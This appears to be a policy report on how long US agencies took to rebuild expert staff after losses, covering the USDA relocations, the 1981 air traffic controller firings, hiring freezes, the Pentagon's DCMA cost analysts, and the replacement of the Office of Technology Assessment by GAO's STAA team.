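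In April 2026 USDA announced another relocation. Its plan, *Economic Research Service Organizational Restructuring*, makes Kansas City the hub for ERS's core economists. Leadership and liaison posts stay in Washington, along with some statistical and outlook work.

ERS could lose many of the people who kept it running through the first move. The department exempted 76 ERS posts from that move in 2019, and 77 ERS employees still worked in Washington in September 2021. Only 83 people in the whole agency then had more than two years' service, and many of them were probably among the Washington staff. According to Farm Policy News, the union representing ERS and NIFA staff said the new move was "effectively dismantling decades of institutional knowledge" and that having fewer researchers at ERS could lead to more research errors.

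Nobody knows yet how many employees will relocate. A deputy secretary predicted to senators in July 2025 that well over half of the department's affected employees would accept (Government Executive, *USDA says reorg disfavors layoffs, predicts most employees will accept relocations*, 2025). But in a plan from the same year, made public in a lawsuit, the department expected "a significant number" to decline. In several union polls, about 80% said they would rather quit than move. By September 2026 the department was claiming that most of those it had asked would relocate. *USDA employees dispute 'inflated' claim that most staff asked to relocate will* (Heckman, 2026) reports that employees thought the figure was too high because they had nothing to lose by saying yes and deciding later. Both the polls and the department's figure are weak evidence, since employees who oppose a move have a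 reason to tell their union they will quit, while those who want a few more months of salary have a reason to tell their employer they will relocate.

A second recovery would probably take longer than the first. While the two agencies rebuilt after 2019, the department hired for them and let people work from home. In 2026, thousands of other department employees also face relocation, and the ERS plan calls for staff and leaders to work together in Kansas City. Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations*, reported that internal data showed the department was preparing for heavy turnover, though it had not studied how many people would leave.

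### The controllers dismissed in 1981

On 3 August 1981 more than 10,000 air traffic controllers went on strike against the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that runs air traffic control. Two days later President Reagan dismissed the strikers who had not returned to work. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998), a collection of papers by FAA staff, puts the number of operational controllers left at 4,669. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who hadn't joined the strike kept the system running.

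"Operational" controllers include trainees who could work some positions alone. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) counts only fully qualified controllers, those certified on every position in their area. Their number fell from 13,200 before the strike to about 3,400 after it. The FAA lost about three-quarters of these controllers, a larger share than either farm agency lost of its staff.

The FAA met its staffing goal four years later, but only because it had lowered the goal. It had 16,200 controllers before the strike, decided that this was more than it needed, and set a new goal of about 12,500, which it reached by September 1985. Only about 9,300 controllers were fully qualified by then, 70% of the number who had been fully qualified before the strike.

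The FAA also wanted 75% of the controllers at every facility to be fully qualified. GAO put the national share at about 66%, but that figure apparently includes about 1,500 assistants, who did clerical work and could not control traffic. Without them, the share would be about 74%. The 20 centres that handle aircraft flying between airports had a serious shortage of fully qualified controllers. Only 53% of their controllers were fully qualified, and none of the centres met the goal. The busiest airport towers and approach facilities averaged 73%, and 32 of the 54 that GAO studied met the goal.

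In its reports to Congress, the FAA used the broader category of operational controllers. It testified in April 1985 that the centres had reached 82% of their goal for operational controllers. Congress could easily have concluded that the centres had nearly recovered, even though almost half their controllers still couldn't do the whole job.

Meanwhile air traffic had reached record levels, so output had recovered well before the number of qualified staff. But GAO surveyed controllers, supervisors and managers and found that fully qualified controllers were spending about 25% more time at radar positions than their managers thought they should. Overtime was high, and 72% of supervisors said the shortage of fully qualified controllers was harming safety. Most respondents still rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better. However, the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body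 that had reviewed the system for the FAA just after the strike, looked at GAO's findings and concluded that the system was no longer as safe as before. GAO recommended restricting air traffic until staffing improved.

### Where recruits and time were lost

The FAA's great advantage in rebuilding was that it already had a way to train complete beginners and find out early who would fail. It had run screening courses at its academy in Oklahoma City since 1976. Before then, about 41% of trainees dropped out at their first workplace, typically after two or three years. In the five years before the strike, that share was 8%, because most of those who would have failed there failed at the academy within months. The strike left this system intact, so the FAA mainly had to enlarge it.

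The first stage was a written aptitude test, which the government gave more than 400,000 times between 1981 and 1992, including repeat attempts. Each test cost about $20, compared with about $10,000 for each person's initial training. Based on their scores, 25,277 applicants went to the academy. Others entered by different routes, such as a scheme for college students. The table follows all entrants, using Broach's figures.

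| Academy course | Entered | Graduated | Fully qualified at first workplace | Share of entrants who qualified there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For centres, 1981–85 | 8,536 | 4,463 | 2,758 | 32% |
| For airport facilities, 1981–85 | 4,997 | 3,390 | 2,538 | 51% |
| Combined course, 1986–92 | 14,392 | 8,148 | 6,245 | 43% |
| Total | 27,925 | 16,001 | 11,541 | 41% |

Some of the others probably qualified later at quieter facilities. Even so, the FAA had to admit nearly five people to the academy for every two who qualified at their first assigned facility. According to GAO, the FAA had expected to lose only 35% of recruits across both stages of training.

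One reason for the losses was that the FAA had used up its usual supply of recruits. Before the strike, 70% of academy entrants had some experience in aviation or air traffic control, often from the armed forces. Only 35% did between 1981 and 1985, and about 21% after that. People who had controlled traffic before were more likely to pass. The pass rate for the centres' course fell from 67% before the strike to 52% after it.

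A trainee who failed at the academy had used little training time, since the later version of the course lasted nine weeks. A trainee who failed at a centre in the early 1980s had typically been there for over a year, taking up an instructor's time. The written test couldn't prevent these later failures because it predicted performance at the academy fairly well but barely predicted success in the field.

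Instructors were the scarcest resource. In 1982 the FAA sent 3,416 trainees to its facilities, compared with 701 in 1980, or about one trainee for every fully qualified controller left in the country. The trainees also shared a limited number of training laboratories. At the centres, 63% to 66% of the academy graduates of 1982–84 eventually qualified. The share rose to 70–75% for those of 1985–88 and 80–83% for those of 1989–91, when each trainee probably got more attention. The FAA changed its selection and its training at about the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to instructors alone, but the pattern is what one would expect if hiring too fast wastes recruits.

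The FAA shortened the time controllers took to qualify, which had averaged four to five years before the strike. After the strike, the government dropped a rule about how long people had to spend in each grade, and some controllers qualified in about half that time. In studies from later in the decade, the average at the centres was about three years, though a few people took six or more.

Hiring was slower than it needed to be for most of the recovery. As late as 1988, recruits waited an estimated 18 months between applying and entering the academy, partly because of background checks and medical reviews. A redesign then cut this to about six weeks. Doing that in 1982 could have shortened the wait by more than a year for each group of recruits, although with so few instructors, many might have had to wait for training instead.

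When the armed forces shrank in 1988, the agency also hired about 600 military controllers, who needed less training and went straight to its facilities without attending the academy. The largest pool of experienced controllers was the people it had dismissed, but the government didn't let them apply again until August 1993.

### When the controller workforce had recovered

Broach gives two end dates for the recovery. The eleven-year figure comes from the summary, where the recovery was complete by mid-1992, soon after the FAA stopped hiring from the general public. In the introduction, the rebuilding lasted until 1995, when about 14,400 controllers were at work. Broach describes that number as near the level before the strike, but it is 11% below GAO's figure of 16,200.

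The number of fully qualified controllers probably recovered somewhat earlier. It grew by almost 1,500 a year between 1981 and 1985, and at that pace would have returned to 13,200 in 1988. The pace may well have slowed, since the FAA still saw a need to hire for another four years. By 1995 it had been hiring only about 100 people a year for some time, so nearly all of its 14,400 controllers must have finished training. The number of qualified controllers therefore took roughly seven to fourteen years to recover, and eleven is a reasonable single estimate.

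Experience took longer still to rebuild, and it recovered unevenly because the FAA had hired a whole generation of controllers at once, mostly people in their twenties. By the late 1990s, the agency expected to need about 500 new controllers a year because so many of that generation would retire around the same time.

### Why one took two years and the other eleven

Part of the gap comes from comparing different measures. ERS took two years to appoint as many economists as it had before, while the FAA took eleven years to have enough fully trained controllers. The table compares the two using more similar measures.

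| Measure | Farm agencies | Controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Two to three years | Four years to a reduced goal; still below the old level after 14 |
| Qualified staff | Two years for ERS economists if recruits count at once; perhaps four to five if new staff need over two years' service | About 11 years, possibly 7 to 14 |
| Quantity of output | About two years | Record traffic within about four years |
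| Experience | Not recovered after two years | A single large generation, due to retire together |

A difference remains even then, and the size of the losses may explain it. The two farm agencies lost an estimated 278 people in fiscal 2019, while the FAA lost about 10,400. In the staffing model, recovery time depends on the proportion of staff lost rather than the number, because a larger agency also has more instructors and classrooms. But the number matters when an employer needs more people than the labour market can supply. ERS wanted a few dozen economists, who work all over the country, whereas the FAA needed thousands of people for a job that hardly anyone outside the government did.

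That makes the supply of trained people a better explanation than size alone. Universities train economists at their own expense before ERS hires them, whereas the FAA had to do nearly all the training itself, with the few instructors it had left. The exceptions on each side fit this explanation. NIFA replaced seven budget staff within months because many organisations employ people who do that work, and controllers from the armed forces could skip the FAA's academy. The explanation would be easier to test if ERS had published how long its recruits took to produce a report without help.

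Formal certification slows the recovery of qualified staff, because a controller counts as fully qualified only once certified on every position in an area. It also makes an incomplete recovery visible. GAO could tell Congress that only 53% of controllers at the centres were fully qualified because the FAA recorded each certificate. An economist counts as an economist from the first day, so staffing figures don't distinguish beginners from experts. ERS may have had a similar shortage in 2021 that nobody could measure.

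Neither case is a close match for a body that assesses technology. Controllers operate a system by following set procedures, and an instructor can watch the results. They don't judge whether a new radar works or whether a company's safety claims are true. ERS economists weigh evidence and make judgements, but about markets and policy. The controllers' record is most useful on training thousands of beginners with too few teachers, and the ERS record on how quickly an agency can hire when it can find people who already know most of the job. A technical body that has to teach its recruits the job would probably take longer than ERS did, even with only a few dozen posts to fill.

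## What audits show about hiring freezes and the rebuilding of Pentagon cost analysts

The farm agencies and the air traffic control service lost most of their staff within months. A hiring freeze removes staff more slowly, and often nobody knows which skills have been lost until there is an audit. US auditors have examined the freezes of the Carter and Reagan years, the loss and partial rebuilding of the Pentagon's ability to check what its contractors charge, and the cuts of 2025.

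### Four freezes, 1977 to 1981

GAO's *Recent Government-Wide Hiring Freezes Prove Ineffective In Managing Federal Employment* (1982) examined three freezes under President Carter and one under President Reagan. Carter let agencies fill three-quarters of vacancies during the first freeze and half during the others. Reagan stopped nearly all hiring, but only for about seven weeks. GAO interviewed officials and read records at ten agencies and at the budget and personnel offices that oversaw the freezes. It concentrated on Carter's third freeze, which began in March 1980, lasted ten months and had the best records.

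None of the freezes reduced federal employment much. The personnel office credited the first with removing 16,800 full-time employees, but 7,099 were teachers at overseas military schools who were away for the summer. By November 1977, five months after that freeze ended, full-time employment was 2,965 below its level when the freeze began. During the third freeze, Carter wanted 20,000 fewer full-time permanent employees by October 1980. The personnel office announced a drop of 23,775 by the end of August, then stopped publishing its monthly figures. By December the drop had shrunk to 8,874, or about half a percent.

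Carter's limits applied only to full-time permanent staff, so some agencies got work done by hiring part-time and temporary workers, paying overtime or using contractors. Two agencies admitted to hiring more people than the rules allowed. The budget office relied on agencies' good faith. It would have struggled to detect violations anyway, because the employment figures it received were weeks old and didn't show full-time permanent staff separately.

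The disruption was much larger in some offices than these totals suggest. The Interior Department had a small office that monitored the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, and the 1980 freeze stopped it from replacing a pipeline engineer and a soils engineer. GAO reported that, largely because of those two vacancies, the office had neither agreed with the pipeline's operator on how to detect sinking ground nor established whether the earthquake monitoring system was reliable. The operator paid the office's monitoring costs, so the vacancies saved the government no money.

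The tax service estimated that the last two freezes had saved $10.9 million in pay and benefits but lost $222 million in taxes, because it had fewer agents and auditors. An agency that wants more staff has a reason to estimate high, but even a tenth of that loss would be twice the savings. Other agencies' evidence was weaker. Officials who managed government loans blamed the freezes for some of the rise in unpaid debts, but couldn't separate that effect from the state of the economy. The congresswoman who had commissioned the report asked GAO not to seek comments from the agencies, so the budget office had no chance to respond in it.

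### Who leaves during a freeze

A hiring freeze can reduce an office's assessment capacity even if no assessors leave. Managers choose which jobs to end in a layoff, but in a freeze they lose whoever happens to leave. In 1980 that often meant clerical staff, who had higher attrition than professionals. Managers who could fill only some of their vacancies also tended to fill the senior ones, which left professionals to do filing and other clerical work. At the Transportation Department, this was part of the reason auditors' reports came out late.

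A hiring freeze can harm an office years after it ends, because the people who would have been hired during it are missing. In an office with steady hiring and 8% attrition, about a fifth of the staff have between five and ten years' service. They know enough to work alone and teach others, and most will stay for years. Five years after the end of a five-year freeze, the office lacks these people. It may have returned to full headcount, but its recruits have to learn from people close to retirement. Hiring more beginners doesn't fill the gap, so the office can only wait or hire people who gained their experience elsewhere.

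### How the Pentagon lost its cost analysts

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) oversees military contracts. Its staff inspect products, track deliveries and check costs, often from offices inside contractors' factories. When only one company can build an aircraft, the government can't rely on competition to keep the price down, so DCMA's cost and price analysts judge whether the company's estimates for labour, materials and overheads are reasonable. They also help negotiate the rates that a contractor may use to price future work, and a mistake in one rate can affect many contracts.

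DCMA's predecessor was formed in 1990 with about 24,000 staff from across the armed services. The workforce then shrank almost every year until 2008. The table uses figures from GAO's *Defense Contract Management Agency* (2011). Workload is the money the government had committed to contracts but not yet paid, adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Civilian staff (full-time equivalents) | Unpaid commitments | Staff per $1 billion |
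|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19,403 | $248 billion | 78 |
| 1999 | 12,786 | $113 billion | 113 |
| 2008 | 9,325 | $208 billion | 45 |
| 2011 | 10,395 | $234 billion | 44 |
| 2015 (planned in 2011) | 13,374 | $268 billion | 50 |

The figures support senior officials' view that the cuts made sense for much of the 1990s. Work fell faster than staff, and DCMA had more people per dollar in 1999 than in 1993. But an agency can evidently have enough people for its workload and still lose a particular skill. By the late 1990s, DCMA had already lost most of its cost and price analysts and had been routinely merging their duties with those of its general contracting staff.

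DCMA kept setting rates without most of its analysts, but by its own account with less discipline and consistency, which exposed the Defense Department to "unacceptable levels of cost risks". An official told GAO that a contracting officer with no analyst to help had, for simplicity, wrongly blended a company's overhead rates into one instead of setting separate rates for manufacturing and administration. With a blended rate, a contract that makes little use of a factory can end up paying for part of it.

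DCMA lost some of its methods as well. In the mid-2000s, when it no longer had enough staff for all its work, it made most of its procedures manual optional so that local offices could adapt to their customers. One official described the result as a "free for all". From 2009, the agency had to write new procedures while hiring the people who would use them.

### Rebuilding the analysts

DCMA began to rebuild in 2008 and 2009, about ten years after it had lost most of its analysts. It set up a centre to recruit and train new ones, and in two years it hired 279 analysts and cost monitors, bringing the total to about 400. Unless many of the recruits had already left, about seven in ten of these staff had arrived within those two years, a slightly higher share than at the National Institute of Food and Agriculture after its move to Kansas City. GAO gives no count of analysts from before the loss,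 so we can't tell from its figures when, or whether, their number recovered.

DCMA hired 166 people agency-wide in fiscal 2009 and 1,221 in fiscal 2011 through a special workforce fund. But its total staff grew by less than 1% in fiscal 2011. Departures probably offset many of the hires, and people who joined late in the year counted as only a small fraction of a full-time post.

Teaching the recruits was a problem because many experienced staff were near the end of their careers. At the end of fiscal 2010, 24% of DCMA's workforce was eligible to retire and another 28% qualified for early retirement incentives. The agency planned to bring back some retirees to teach. It also reorganised its offices by trade. Inspectors, engineers and contracting staff had previously worked in mixed teams, where a new inspector might have a supervisor who had never done inspections.

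The Defense Department gave the new analysts more work before they had finished training. The Defense Contract Audit Agency had been auditing many of the contractors' price proposals. In September 2010 the department told it to stop auditing most fixed-price proposals below $10 million and most proposals below $100 million for contracts that reimburse a company's costs. The previous thresholds were $650,000 and $10 million, respectively. DCMA expected about 1,250 extra requests in the first year.

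In 2012 the DoD Inspector General found that DCMA was not prepared to do this work and estimated that the change would cost $249.1 million a year in lost potential returns from audits. The department kept the new limits because the audit agency had used the time it saved to reduce its backlog and was finding more questionable costs for every dollar it examined. The change may have been worthwhile overall, even if DCMA did its share badly.

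Three years later, the DoD Inspector General's *Follow up on the Actions to Improve … Cost Analysis Function* (2015) checked DCMA's files against a list of federal and agency rules. The share of applicable items that failed fell from 76% in the 13 files from the earlier review to 34% in 15 files from 2014 and early 2015, though every newer file had at least one fault. Common faults included no record of a risk assessment and no statement of whether each cost was reasonable.

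This is evidence of real but incomplete improvement. The samples were small, and a checklist of what analysts wrote down can't show whether they were right. DCMA's own reviewers checked only that a supervisor had approved each report. The agency also couldn't say reliably how many analyses it had done or how much they had saved. It had planned to fix its data system, but a new rule about approving software projects over $1 million delayed the work. The DoD Inspector General did conclude that DCMA had shown it could do the analyses.

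The quality of the work seems to have recovered more slowly than the number of qualified staff. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense Acquisition Workforce* (2016) describes a DCMA contracting job in which a recruit had two years to obtain a certificate that required nine courses and two years' experience. If the analysts took about as long, nearly all of those hired by 2011 would have qualified by 2013. The files with the 34% failure rate dated from at least a year later. A recovery in quality was therefore still unproven about six years after rebuilding began and about sixteen years after the loss.

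Official ratings can hide a loss of capacity for even longer. GAO looked at 17 large contractors in 2011 and found that the audit agency, itself short of staff, had not audited the accounting systems of ten of them in the previous four years, although its guidelines required it to. It had last audited one of the ten in 1998. DCMA's contracting officers still rated all ten systems as adequate or approved. GAO suggested labelling such systems "unassessed". The department only partly agreed, because it worried that changing the ratings automatically would disrupt purchasing.

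### A fund to protect hiring

DCMA's decline was part of a larger decline in the defence acquisition workforce, which includes everyone who formally develops, buys or manages equipment and services for the US armed forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, this workforce shrank by nearly half between fiscal 1989 and fiscal 1999, to 124,000 people, largely because Congress had ordered cuts. It then grew by 24%, or about 30,000 people, between fiscal 2008 and early fiscal 2016.

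Much of the rebuilding depended on the Defense Acquisition Workforce Development Fund, which Congress created in 2008. The law required the department to put a set amount into the fund each year, an amount that the defence secretary could reduce only to a specified minimum. The department could spend the money only on recruiting, training and keeping acquisition staff. In fiscal 2015 the fund paid for 799 hires.

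The fund proved its value in March 2011, when the defence secretary froze civilian hiring but let recruitment through the fund continue. Hutton (2011), in *Acquisition Workforce*, told Congress about this exception, but also warned that the ordinary budget would have to take over the salaries the fund paid at first. Some DCMA managers didn't know whether they would have the money to keep the people they were training.

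Budget cuts interrupted the rebuilding. In 2010 the department halted a programme to bring contractors' work back in-house, and it later said that automatic spending cuts, unpaid leave and hiring freezes had made growth harder. In fiscal 2015 it put $560 million into the fund instead of the required $700 million. The shortfall may have done little harm, because so much money was unspent that the House of Representatives soon proposed letting the department contribute nothing for a year.

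Some of the growth also came from relabelling existing jobs, which raises the official headcount without adding anyone who can check a contract. The number of civilians in the acquisition workforce rose from about 118,000 to 133,000 in fiscal 2010 alone, three-quarters of the increase the department had planned for 2015. According to Hutton, about 5,900 of the new members were hires through the fund or replacements for contractors. Another 8,500 or so came from other hiring, transfers between career fields and relabelling.

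The recovery also appears more or less complete depending on the starting year. Some defence officials and researchers blame the cuts of the 1990s for lasting shortages of trained people. By their reasoning, 1998 is too low a baseline, because by then Congress had been ordering reductions since fiscal 1996 and DCMA had lost more than a quarter of its 1993 staff. In December 2015 the workforce was still more than a third smaller than in 1989, although changes in definition make that comparison rough. Contract spending had grown about twice as fast as the workforce since 2001.

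The department told the Congressional Research Service that it had met its rebuilding goal and that over 96% of the workforce held the certificates their jobs required. GAO had recommended measuring whether certification training made people better at the work, but the department refused, saying its existing measures were good enough. Its claim to have recovered therefore rests mainly on headcount and certificates, and the DCMA files give reason not to rely on either.

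### The freeze of 2025

The 2025 freeze had a much larger effect than the freezes of the Carter and Reagan years. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the Defense Department's civilian staff fell by 78,375, or 9.9%, during 2025. Of those who left, 46,229 took offers of paid leave in return for resigning, but many of them would probably have left anyway, since total departures were only about 19,000 above the usual number. Hiring was about 59,000 below its usual level, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the loss.

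The same thing happened across most of the government. At 22 large agencies, including the nuclear regulator, about 378,000 people left in 2025 and 127,000 joined, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). By June 2026 the government had extended its freeze indefinitely. The 1982 audit showed that short or partial freezes barely reduce employment, but a long freeze that covers most jobs clearly can, and it will leave a correspondingly larger missing cohort.

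The Defense Department exempted some kinds of jobs from its hiring freeze, including many medical ones, but gave contract auditors no blanket exemption. The Defense Contract Audit Agency repeatedly asked to hire auditors between March and August 2025. It obtained some exemptions, and in August it was asking to fill 40 more posts. It had exempted its auditors from the first resignation offer but didn't try to exempt them from the second, because the defence secretary had said that exemptions should be rare. Officials told GAO that auditors make up so much of the agency that exempting them all would not have met that standard.

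DCMA had 9,471 civilian employees at the start of September 2025, close to its 2008 low. Most of the people who had accepted the resignation offers were still on the payroll. The department's total civilian staff fell by another 5% that month, so DCMA may well have ended the year smaller than it was before the rebuilding began. According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog for government contractors, some reviews are likely to be late or rushed, and others are likely to go to people who know less about the company under review, though AI tools may make up for some of the lost staff.

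The cuts may have removed particular skills without anyone recording the loss, as happened with the cost analysts. By law, the department must study how planned civilian staff cuts would affect seven factors, including workload and readiness. GAO examined 14 parts of the department that had planned cuts between 2023 and 2025, and only one could document that it had considered all seven factors. DCMA had no documents for four of the seven. The department also had no plan to study the lessons of the 2025 cuts, although it agreed to make one.

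Some hiring has resumed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Seek 6,000 Civilian Hires* reports that the two services want to recruit civilians after the cuts. If many of those posts are technical, they will have waited less than two years to start rebuilding, whereas DCMA waited about ten to start replacing its cost analysts.

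## The Office of Technology Assessment and what replaced it in the US Congress

Congress waited more than twice as long as the Pentagon to start replacing the experts it had lost. It stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 and had no comparable team until the Government Accountability Office (GAO) created one in January 2019. That team doubled in size in under two years and passed OTA's old staff limit in about four years, so most of the recovery time passed before the team existed. It is less clear whether the new team does everything OTA did.

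### What OTA did

Congress set up OTA in 1972 because Congress depended on the executive branch for technical advice. Committees often had to judge a programme on the testimony of the scientists who had devised it and would spend the money. During the debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history of the office and attempts to revive it.

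OTA's job was to tell Congress early about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. The law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it analysed other people's evidence. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, set its policies and appointed its director. Only committee chairs and the board could ask for a study, though the director could also start one after consulting the board.

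An OTA study began with staff, contractors and a panel of outsiders working out what to ask. The staff then collected information, consulted experts and interest groups, and sent a draft to outside reviewers. The finished report compared policy options but did not recommend one. The process generally took 18 months or longer, although OTA also provided briefings, testimony and shorter papers along the way. OTA produced about 750 publications of all kinds before it closed. Its budget in fiscal 1995 was $21.3 million, or about $33 million in 2019 prices.

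Sources disagree about how many people worked at OTA. *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) gives about 150, while one congressman spoke of 190 jobs in the debate over closing the office. Federal budget documents list 143 people for every year from fiscal 1985 to 1991, then 193, 210 and 197 in the next three years. OTA probably didn't grow that suddenly, because Congress capped it at 143 employees from fiscal 1985 until it closed. The Congressional Research Service suggests that OTA may have started counting contractors in 1992. If so, contractors did the work of 50 to 70 people on top of the 143 employees. A replacement with 143 employees and no contractors would then be a quarter to a third smaller than what Congress lost.

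### Why Congress stopped funding it

The new Republican majority of 1995 wanted to cut spending across the government, including on Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, said that OTA had done a good job but that other bodies did the same work. He named GAO, the National Academy of Sciences, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers legislators' research questions. In 1979 a Democratic senator, Jim Sasser, had already said that colleagues kept asking him whether OTA duplicated other agencies' studies.

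Even OTA's supporters complained that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later said that reports had too often come out well after Congress had decided. Rush Holt, a physicist and congressman who tried to revive the office, replied in effect that good reports stay useful for years, as many of OTA's still were in 2006.

Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, especially about President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused one of its divisions of being more interested in discrediting the shield than in balanced analysis. Three outside reviewers defended the OTA study, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Holt thought OTA had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Democrats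 had dominated Congress for most of OTA's existence, so Republicans had some reason to doubt its neutrality even if its analysis was sound.

Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of OTA's analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) instead of closing the office completely. This would have cut about 50 of the 190 jobs and reduced the annual cost from $22 million to $15 million. A Senate committee objected that taking over OTA's functions would substantially harm CRS, and the final law transferred neither the people nor the money. Congress therefore lost the experienced staff who could have trained recruits later.

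### Whether other bodies filled the gap

If Packard was right about duplication, the other bodies should have been able to take over OTA's work easily. Congress at first turned to the National Academies, the group of scientific bodies that includes the one Packard named. It requested 59 of their reports in 1997 and 1998, up from the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress, but requests had returned to their usual level by 2001–02. The Academies were no faster than OTA. According to Peter Blair, who worked at the Academies and wrote a book about OTA, their studies took an average of 18 months, often after six to nine months spent arranging a contract.

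CRS mostly answers questions within hours, days or weeks, and Congress has never instructed it to do technology assessments. In 1999 it moved many of its science analysts into units covering subjects such as energy and health. Its managers believed the change improved their analysis, but Blair thought it greatly diluted CRS's expertise in science policy. GAO didn't set up its small technology centre until 2000.

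Packard's argument therefore looks weak, at least as a prediction. The other bodies had some of the same skills, but none soon began producing studies like OTA's in similar numbers. The evidence is not conclusive, because a Congress that had just closed its technology office may have wanted fewer long reports on technology, whoever wrote them.

### Twenty-three years without a dedicated team

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. To reopen the office, Congress would have needed only to fund it, appoint a new board and let the board choose a director. Instead, it gave GAO small amounts of work.

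| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1996 | OTA's closing-down money ends |
| 2001 | Congress tells GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment |
| November 2002 | GAO publishes the trial, on using biometrics for border security |
| 2004 | Bills to give GAO a legal mandate for such work fail, and the House rejects $30 million for a GAO assessment centre |
| Fiscal 2008 | Congress provides $2.5 million for GAO's assessments |
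| 2018 | Congress tells GAO to create a more prominent science office |
| January 2019 | GAO creates the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) |
| 2019 | The House votes for $6 million to reopen OTA, but the final law leaves it out |

For its trial, GAO used its normal audit methods and held two meetings where 35 outside experts gave advice. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year.

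The wait to rebuild OTA's capacity ended in 2018 and 2019, when Congress asked for a larger office and GAO began hiring for it. Rebuilding could also be dated from the 2002 trial, which would mean it took 17 years to produce a proper team, but GAO was not building up to OTA's size in those years. For fiscal 2005 it asked for four new posts and some contract support, enough for one assessment a year. In 2014 a Senate committee praised the work but said tight budgets had limited it.

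The Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that advises federal agencies on their procedures, also lost its funding in 1995 but came back much sooner, reopening in 2009 with $1.5 million. OTA at its old size would have cost more than $30 million a year, and some Republicans still associated its name with the missile shield.

Holt led the early campaign to revive OTA, and two other Democrats, Bill Foster and Mark Takano, later took it up. The idea eventually gained some Republican support. In September 2019 Takano and a Republican senator, Thom Tillis, introduced nearly identical bills to rename the office and speed up its work. The bills would have addressed two of the old complaints by letting any member of Congress request a study and letting staff give quick advice without the board's approval. A House committee on modernising Congress also recommended an improved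 OTA, but the House left that out of the modernisation resolution it passed in March 2020.

### How quickly GAO built its team

GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) gives STAA's staff for each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | STAA staff |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 49 |
| 2020 | 98 |
| 2021 | 116 |
| 2022 | 136 |
| 2023 | 157 |
| 2024 | 166 |
| 2025 | 175 (planned) |

GAO originally planned for STAA to have 70 people by September 2019 and eventually between 100 and 140, depending on demand from Congress. STAA passed both 140 and OTA's limit of 143 employees during fiscal 2023. Headcount therefore took about 27 years to recover after OTA closed, but only about four after GAO created STAA. GAO (2022) expected STAA to have 149 staff by September 2022 and 165 in 2023, but it fell short by 13 in 2022 and eight in 2023.

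STAA roughly doubled in size in less than two years. That is much faster than the staffing model's limit on training would allow, though some of the growth may have come from transfers within GAO. The team had the advantage of starting with 49 people from existing GAO units who already worked on science and technology. GAO also had its own reviewers, legal access to agencies' records and a standing arrangement with the National Academies for finding experts. Like the farm agencies in Kansas City, it could hire people whom universities had already trained.

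STAA's output rose later than its headcount. It had issued 12 technology assessments by July 2022, about three and a half a year. It issued another 20 by February 2025, almost eight a year, although its staff had grown by less than a third. New staff probably became more productive as they finished their first long projects. But GAO had also begun to write more concise assessments, so the work grew less than the number of reports.

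Comparing STAA's staff with OTA's is also misleading, because STAA has other duties. By early 2025 it had written 67 audit reports on federal science programmes, and in 2024 it helped with 212 GAO reports. Fifteen of its staff work in a laboratory that builds data tools for auditors. GAO's figures don't show how many of STAA's 166 staff write technology assessments. If fewer than 143 do, which seems likely, Congress still has fewer employees doing OTA's main job than it had in 1995.

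GAO has acquired scientific expertise. In 1995 Senator Daniel Inouye defended OTA by calling GAO an organisation of "auditors and accountants, not scientists". By 2025, 42 STAA staff had doctorates and many others had master's degrees. A doctorate doesn't show that someone can run an assessment, though, and GAO doesn't publish how many of its staff can.

Almost none of OTA's working experience can have passed directly to STAA, because an analyst who was 40 when OTA closed would have been in their sixties when GAO created the new team. OTA's reports survived, and GAO had 17 years' practice with its own assessments, but GAO still had to write down a method. It drafted a handbook on designing assessments, invited public comments for a year and published the final version in 2021.

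### What STAA does differently

| | OTA | STAA |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Board of 12 legislators, half from each party | Head of GAO, with advice from a council of 23 outside experts |
| Legal basis | Its own law | GAO's general powers and instructions attached to spending bills |
| Who can start a study | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting it | Congress, or GAO on its own initiative |
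| Policy options | Yes, without recommendations | In most assessments since 2019 |
| Speed | Generally 18 months or longer for an assessment | About three months for a two-page summary, longer for an assessment |
| Publications | About 750 of all kinds in more than two decades | 32 assessments, 53 two-page summaries and 67 audits by early 2025 |

STAA is better suited to quick questions than OTA was. In 2024 it gave technical advice more than 90 times, to over a dozen committees and more than 20 members or their staff, sometimes within 24 hours. In 2023 and 2024, STAA and other GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills. OTA also gave informal advice, so the difference may be smaller than it appears from these counts.

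GAO has also addressed one of the main criticisms of its earlier assessments, that they offered few policy options. GAO (2019) told Congress that it had begun to include them, and its 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine, which aims to repair or replace damaged tissue, offered 11.

Losing the board matters more, because it gave both parties some control over OTA and gave the legislators who sat on it a reason to read the reports and defend the office. But some critics said OTA served mainly the board and so had too few supporters elsewhere in Congress, and OTA was accused of bias even though the board had equal numbers from each party. GAO's STAA can serve more members, but nobody in Congress has a formal duty to look after it. GAO must also give priority to work that laws or committees require, so long-range studies that nobody has requested compete for the remaining time.

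### The argument over a separate office

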